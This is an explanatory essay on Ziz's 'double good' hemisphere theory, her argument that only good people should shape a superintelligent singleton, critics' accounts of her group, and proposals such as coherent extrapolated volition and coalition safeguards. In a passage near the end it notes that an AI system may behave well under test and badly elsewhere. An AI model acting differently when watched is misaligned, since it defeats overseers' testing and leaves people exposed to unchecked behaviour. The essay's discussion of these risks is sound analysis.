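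The ranking made other people's objections less useful as a check. Viliam argues in *Two hemispheres* that it was "blatantly self-serving" for Ziz to call herself wholly good and her listener half good, because it implied that she was right whenever they disagreed. The theory doesn't strictly imply this, since it is about values, and a person with perfect values can still get facts wrong. But others could always attribute a single good person's objection to that person's nongood hemisphere, while Ziz, as a double good, had no such hemisphere. In *Case study: CFAR*, Danielson dismisses criticism in this way, as yet another right hemisphere trying to discredit the group's statements.

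Another double good person could have contradicted Ziz on equal terms, but someone first had to recognise them as double good. A commenter under Danielson's post quotes Ziz telling a fellow blogger she was glad "to finally have an equal", which suggests that she hadn't met many. Danielson remembers her as more open to doubt than this suggests, and thinks she was too careful to act fully on an idea while something about it still seemed wrong. But Danielson began to doubt only after leaving, prompted by neighbours who had no part in the theory.

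### What Ziz told her recruits

Mojave writes that Ziz told the people she was recruiting, "almost without exception", that they were single good. Mojave refers readers to the blogger Jay W for examples but gives no count, so the claim rests on hostile testimony.

Even if this is true, it wouldn't by itself show that Ziz was insincere. By the population shares Mojave reports, only about one in twenty people with a good hemisphere has two, so "single good" would be the right label for nearly all her recruits if each had at least one. But a label given to almost everyone provides almost no information about any particular person.

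The label could still affect people strongly. In Mojave's account, Ziz found the part of a person's identity that mattered most to them and told them that their other half was the opposite. She told people who thought of themselves as good that half of them was irredeemably evil, and people who thought of themselves as amoral that half of them was a saint. Either way, they had to rely on Ziz to interpret a part of themselves that only she could see. Mojave says that the group encouraged members to name each hemisphere, and that Ziz urged recruits to distance themselves from family, friends and partners. Jay W, whom Mojave quotes, says that Ziz tried to break up a happy marriage so that one spouse could spend more time trying to save the world.

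Viliam guesses that the two inner people come from dissociation, which would also explain why the label might feel true. People would sort their traits into two characters, one with the traits Ziz approves of and one with the rest, and then feel as if they had discovered them.

People judged single good may also have been under suspicion. Another commenter under Danielson's post says that Ziz, in comments on her own blog, wrote about killing any single good friends or followers who stepped out of line. The commenter took this seriously but acknowledged that Danielson might not have.

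Ziz agreed with her critics that the idea was dangerous. Her glossary calls it an "infohazard", meaning information that can harm the people who learn it. Ziz thought the danger was that the theory woke a real second person, who might be an enemy, whereas Viliam, one of the critics, thinks it leads people to invent one.

The most serious disagreement is over Maia Pasek, a blogger who took up the theory and died by suicide. Ziz attributed the death to conflict between Pasek's hemispheres. Mojave, relying on an unnamed informant, blames sessions with Ziz, a lack of proper sleep, and Pasek's existing suicidal impulses. An acquaintance who commented under *my journey to the dark side* remembered Pasek as disciplined and not prone to inner turmoil, and pointed instead to a bleak philosophical conclusion about the value of life and to Pasek's isolation, in which Pasek was talking mainly to Ziz.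 Danielson says that they and Ziz tried to argue Pasek out of it, and that both believed Pasek was mostly doing better. None of these accounts establishes a cause, and suicide seldom has only one. If Danielson's is accurate, Ziz was trying to help and badly misjudged the state of someone she was in close touch with.

Slimepriestess, a sympathetic reader of Sinceriously, disputes parts of the critics' picture. In a podcast interview she described a loose set of people who read one another's blogs and argued on the same chat servers. She said they had no central organisation and didn't ask Ziz what to do each day. She also said that Mojave made up the sleep exercise (see *Two hemispheres*). If she is right, explanations that depend on sleepless sessions lose much of their support. But her account doesn't establish whether Ziz handed out the label, and people can defer to someone's judgement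 of their character without taking daily orders from her. Danielson also denies that there was a cult before they left in 2022, and compares the group's private jargon to that of any circle of intellectual friends.

Ziz's influence varied from person to person. One commenter under *my journey to the dark side* thought Sinceriously was a very good blog but Ziz was an unskilled manipulator, whose attempts to sway them were "transparently obvious". They kept the ideas they liked and ignored the rest. Another had recently begun to face distress they had repressed for about fifteen years. They recognised their own suspicions about what others thought of them in the way Ziz modelled other people's thoughts. They felt "a full cognitive assault" when reading her and resolved never to open the blog again, though they blamed their reaction mostly on their own troubles.

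## Deciding whom to trust with AI

Ziz cared so much about who was good because she expected a superintelligent AI to make somebody's values permanent. She never laid out the argument in steps, but *Net Negative* and her comments under it contain most of it:

1. A singleton, probably a superintelligent AI, will settle the future of all sentient life. Ziz states this, or at least takes it for granted throughout.
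2. The singleton will have the values of the people who build it or influence its builders. This premise is an inference from how she behaved. When she considered leaving the field, she intended to stop even reading what the rationalists wrote, in case she affected the singleton by accident.
3. Nongood people will let the singleton cause or permit vast suffering, above all among animals. Ziz states the substance of this. Her distrust of people who are indifferent to animals extended even to a future in which nobody had a practical reason to prey on them. She adopted the word "nongood" later.
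4. So only good people should shape the singleton. This is also an inference. The nearest she comes to it is a comment claiming "a monopoly on paths to victory for good in this world".

Beyond the first three steps, the conclusion requires that someone can tell who is good and that good people are wise enough to use the power well. People are bad at telling who is good, and in 2016 Ziz doubted that she was wise enough.

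### Ziz asks for a verdict

Lecturers at the workshop said that most people who tried to do something about AI would probably do more harm than good. Ziz was afraid of being one of those people. She had heard that Shane Legg had supposedly warned MIRI early on that deep learning would lead to superintelligence, begged it to change its approach, and then co-founded DeepMind. She thought he had very likely made things worse, and she recognised herself in him. All of this is her recollection, written years later.

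Ziz asked Person A whether they expected her to be net negative, and Person A said yes. After sleeping for most of a day, she proposed a vote by Person A and two other people she considered qualified. If two of the three agreed that she would do harm, she would permanently leave effective altruism, AI safety and the rationalists, change her name, lose touch with her old contacts and live as an ordinary person. She asked only that the judges first spend at least a full day evaluating her.

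Her model was the "last judge", an idea she remembered from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on what goal to give an AI. After the programmers had defined a good goal as well as they could, one human would look at a prediction of the resulting future and could veto it. Ziz saw that this was risky, since a person from 3,000 years ago might veto a future much better than their own. But she thought a small outside correction would probably improve on her own judgement, even if handing over more control would make things worse.

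Ziz was willing to defer to Person A about consequences, but said she would follow her own values if they disagreed because their values differed. Even disagreements about consequences were hard to settle. Person A thought Ziz would most likely do slightly more good than harm but that the worst outcomes outweighed this, and mentioned some large "drama" that would hurt the rationalist community. Ziz cared mostly about the best outcomes, in which she helped save the world.

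Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether someone should stay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that the person does 1 unit of good, a 15% chance that they do 20 units of harm, and a 5% chance that they do a great deal of good, *x* units. The expected result is 0.8 − 3 + 0.05*x*, which is positive only if *x* is more than 44. A judge who thinks *x* is 10 will tell the person to leave, and one who thinks it is 100 will tell them to stay.

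Person A put off involving the others, and Ziz doesn't describe any vote. The two talked through the week, and Person A finally said that Ziz would probably not be net negative if she took a long course in "circling", a group exercise in which people say what they feel about one another. Ziz applied for a shorter course, which Person A thought would probably be enough. Person A's judgment was a weak basis for giving up her life's plan if ten weekends of group conversation could reverse it.

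In her later comments, Ziz says she still believes much of what she learned from these people about AI, but she calls MIRI and CFAR "fallen" and no longer thinks they do any good. She asks who else near the field claims to be purely good, and suggests that anyone who doesn't might lie to discredit her. She had heard of two people making somewhat similar claims, and she dismissed them both. In 2016 she had been willing to let three people overrule her, but by the time she wrote these comments, there was hardly anyone whose objection she would have had to take seriously. She had come to believe grave accusations against the two organisations, so it made sense for her to stop trusting their leaders, but that didn't mean her own judgement no longer needed a check.

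### The leaflet's threat

The leaflet that Ziz's group brought to the 2019 protest took the argument further. In a passage that Mojave reproduces, the writers ask what would prevent an "evil/unjust singleton". They reject the answer that nobody will have a motive for predation once everyone has plenty, because "Indifference is not enough". They add that evil can capture things but can't create them, and that "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". They also warn readers against feeling safe because of this, which probably means that good people have to win first.

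Mojave takes the passage as a threat against nongood people, especially those who work towards superintelligence without being vegan. The writers name nobody, but "would build" covers people who haven't built anything yet. If indifference to animals is enough to make someone a builder of hell, Mojave's reading is reasonable. The writers don't say who would do the punishing, or when. Mojave says that Ziz favours "Nuremberg Trials" after the singularity for people who ate meat, but concedes that Ziz doesn't write about this publicly.

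Once good people controlled the singleton, nobody else could build hell, so punishing those who might have built it would protect no one. The threat makes more sense as a deterrent, meant to change what AI researchers do now.

Mojave also accuses the group of wanting a "vegan hegemony" in place of liberal society. Mojave is an opponent, but the leaflet does show that the group imagined good people ruling over everyone else.

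### Giving everyone a say

Yudkowsky worried about AI builders' values long before Ziz did and wanted them to matter less. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he wrote that AI programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed.

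In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should look at what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky thought that extending this to everyone would also allow for moral progress. He listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that people might one day see as crimes.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could block a weak and confused one held by 60%, and blocking something would take less agreement than making it happen. He revised parts of the proposal within two days of writing it but kept the main idea.

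A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, applies this to animals. It argues that vegans shouldn't need to seize control of the AI, because hardly anyone would get much out of hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them everything else they wanted. A small minority that strongly objected could therefore prevent it. The proposal doesn't give animals votes of their own, because humans might be wrong about how much animals matter, the animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them.

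If Yudkowsky is right, even Ziz's figures don't justify rule by the good, since a few percent of people could protect animals as long as everyone else was merely indifferent. The plan fails if many people positively want others to suffer. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 90% of people turn out to be "selfish bastards" who would happily own artificial people as slaves. His remedy has several stages:

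- The AI works out what everyone would want.
- The extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project can approve or reject the result but can't edit it.
- If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out whatever in people would act without any concern for others if it had the power.
- The contributors' wishes then approve or reject the second result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

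This brings back part of Ziz's question, because whether other people's values count now depends on the contributors' values. But the contributors have only a veto. And nobody has to sort people into types beforehand, because the second attempt excludes parts of people's decision-making rather than whole people.

Yudkowsky added another problem in 2023, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose people bargain over the future, and a random person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose also that 1% of people truly want to create hell for everyone else, the other 99% would create heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For someone in the majority, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is worse than an empty universe, so the 1% could demand nearly everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody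 should set up the bargaining that way, and that humans probably shouldn't try to build the system at their present level of intelligence.

### If a bad person were in charge

LessWrong readers debated a harder case in April 2026, in which an AI takes its values from one bad ruler. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026; CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition) that the result would probably be far better than an empty universe or one run on inhuman values. He wrote that dictators commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, which a ruler nobody could overthrow would not need to do. He added that dictators also have friends and people they love. Habryka guessed that Putin was at about the 90th percentile for evil, because reaching the top selects mostly for competence.

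He also answered the worry about farm animals, though without mentioning Ziz. The best possible cow for producing meat is just fat and muscle cells growing in something like a factory, so it can't feel anything. If some suffering did remain, a ruler would need to care only a tiny amount to have the AI remove it. This is a good reply to Ziz's third premise for farming, but it doesn't cover suffering that nobody plans. An indifferent person who liked forests might fill new planets with wild animals, along with their hunger and disease.

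The first replies were mostly pessimistic. One commenter argued that some people enjoy terrorising others and would make their victims suffer for its own sake. A religious zealot might stop believing in God and still want hell to exist. A very selfish ruler might leave most of the universe empty and keep a small court of people who lived and died at the ruler's whim. The commenter thought Putin with a superintelligence would be worse than extinction. Habryka answered that he was over 90% confident about Putin, though less sure how common such cruelty was in general.

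Another commenter doubted that Putin would do the reflecting at all. This seems the strongest objection in practice. Habryka's argument is about what a ruler would want after learning a great deal and thinking for a long time, but a ruler with an obedient AI could give orders without doing either.

David Althaus and colleagues make the pessimistic case in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They worry, as Ziz did, that an AI could faithfully serve someone with terrible values. In a reply to a reader, one of them writes that the values of whoever holds power matter most, and that superintelligence could make the imbalance of power nearly infinite. Althaus and his colleagues define fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. By their count, fanaticism was a major cause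 of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

They also surveyed 1,084 people about hell. Some respondents agreed that, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. They also chose "forever" again in a separate question and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of people met all three conditions, and in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey 19–25% did. These shares are far above the 1% in Cederborg's example, though agreeing in a survey is much easier than acting on it, and people might change their minds on reflection.

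These findings support Ziz's fear about who might control AI, but not her way of sorting people. Althaus and colleagues treat fanaticism as a matter of degree and warn against calling fanatics irredeemably evil, because many can reform. Ziz's division between a few good people and a permanently nongood majority resembles the second feature on their list. Many survey respondents who wanted a hell presumably thought they were on the side of good, as the leaflet's writers did.

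### Can only good people cooperate?

Ziz also claims that only good people can cooperate reliably. If that were true, a group of AI builders with both good and nongood members would be unsafe. Ziz comes close to this view in a comment under *Net Negative*, where she writes that in the long run you should trust people only if you trust "their optimization out to infinity", meaning that you would be happy for them to pursue their goals without limit.

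Critics call the claim unfounded. People with different aims often cooperate because they expect to meet again or a court will enforce their contract. In the experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, the strangers usually cooperated, even though they would have earned more by cheating. If only about 5% of people have a good hemisphere, nearly all of that cooperation came from nongood people. Ziz herself assumed, in her advice to her "evil" readers, that they could cooperate.

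Defenders reply that good people share a goal, the welfare of all sentient beings, so they don't need contracts or courts. A selfish partner will cheat when it benefits them, whereas a good partner has nothing to gain by cheating. This argument has some merit, especially where one side could become too powerful for anyone to punish. But people with the same goal can still disagree about how to reach it. At the workshop, Person A asked Ziz to imagine the two of them in a fight to the death. Ziz imagined that they had the same values but one of them had become convinced of something disastrously stupid, which she thought was the most realistic case.

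Person A had a different idea of cooperation, in which people let their values shift a little towards one another's. Ziz asked what they would do in a world where everyone valued something alien and was willing to wipe out sentient beings for it. Person A said they would come to value the alien thing somewhat if others came to value what Person A valued in return. Ziz refused to change her own values this way and called it "conspiring with a foreign power". Her example shows why people shouldn't trade away some values. But people can make a deal without changing what they value, as they do in most agreements between strangers.

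### Character and checks

Choosing good people to build AI would help only if they could also get their values into it. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2004 that without a technical way to do this, a designer's intentions would make no difference. For example, a kind person who trained an AI to make people smile might create one that covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

The problem may be easier than it looked then. A participant in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether AI systems can learn what "good" means, now thinks the most efficient way for them to become capable involves learning nearly all human concepts, and that this makes it much easier to get them to act well. If so, an AI would get its idea of goodness from humanity at large as well as from its makers, though its makers would still decide whether it acted on that idea.

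Outside testing has an advantage over judging a developer's character because others can check the results. A tester can give an AI system a dangerous task, record what it does and let a rival tester repeat the experiment, which nobody can do with a person's core. Tests also help well-meaning developers, since good intentions don't prevent technical mistakes. But a system may behave well under test and badly elsewhere, so someone also needs the legal power to stop it.

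Some current proposals try to limit what any one person or group can do with AI. The philosopher Will MacAskill told Robert Wiblin in February 2026 that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. He also opposed locking in today's best guess about what a good future is. Althaus and colleagues want controls on computing power, better security against theft, and measures to stop anyone from using AI to stage a coup. These proposals work even if some of the people involved aren't good, as long as enough people in different positions can notice a bad plan and block it.

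Democracies can fail at this too. In a discussion of their essay, Althaus and colleagues accept that the United States bears substantial responsibility for the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which they blame largely on fanatical anti-communism. A coalition would therefore need checks on its own members.

Screening people by character could also make a safety agreement impossible. In *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace argues that stopping dangerous AI research worldwide requires the Chinese Communist Party's support, so demanding "no authoritarians" would drive away a partner humanity needs for its survival. A coalition of only good people, as Ziz defined them, would exclude at least 95% of people in every country, including most of those whose cooperation it needed.

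### Did the doctrine lead to violence?

Some commentators have treated the theory as the cause of the killings that authorities connect with people around Ziz. Slimepriestess disagreed in her podcast interview, saying the group's extreme actions came mainly from taking radical veganism and left-wing anarchism seriously. On those views, everyone who eats meat is complicit in atrocities, the government has no legitimate authority, landlords are parasites, and people may take justice into their own hands. People can reach these conclusions without the theory's claims about brain hemispheres.

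A LessWrong commenter objected that very few radical vegans or anarchists kill anyone, so their views can't be the main explanation. Another replied that such violence has not been extremely rare, citing the Bonnot Gang, a band of anarchist robbers in France before the First World War, and the Red Army Faction in West Germany. Both can be right, because political beliefs may help explain what a violent group does even when most people who hold them are peaceful.

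A third commenter, who shares the group's concern for animals, argued that killing meat-eaters is a poor way to help animals, since persuading one person to go vegan would save as many animals as killing that person, and it is legal. Someone who turned to violence for animals' sake would presumably choose the heads of meat companies. The commenter suspected that the group fought whoever was nearby, such as a landlord or the police, because it believed in always escalating conflicts. Slimepriestess reportedly denied that Ziz held this belief.

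The choice of victims fits anarchism better than it fits Ziz's argument about AI. Lind was a landlord and Maland a border agent, and the news reports don't suggest that anyone died because of their work on AI or in the meat industry. Some sympathisers say the 2022 attack on Lind was self-defence. If so, it may not need an ideological explanation. There is no public evidence so far that anyone chose a victim by judging whether their core was good. The typology could still have mattered indirectly, because people who think almost everyone is permanently nongood have little reason to try persuasion.
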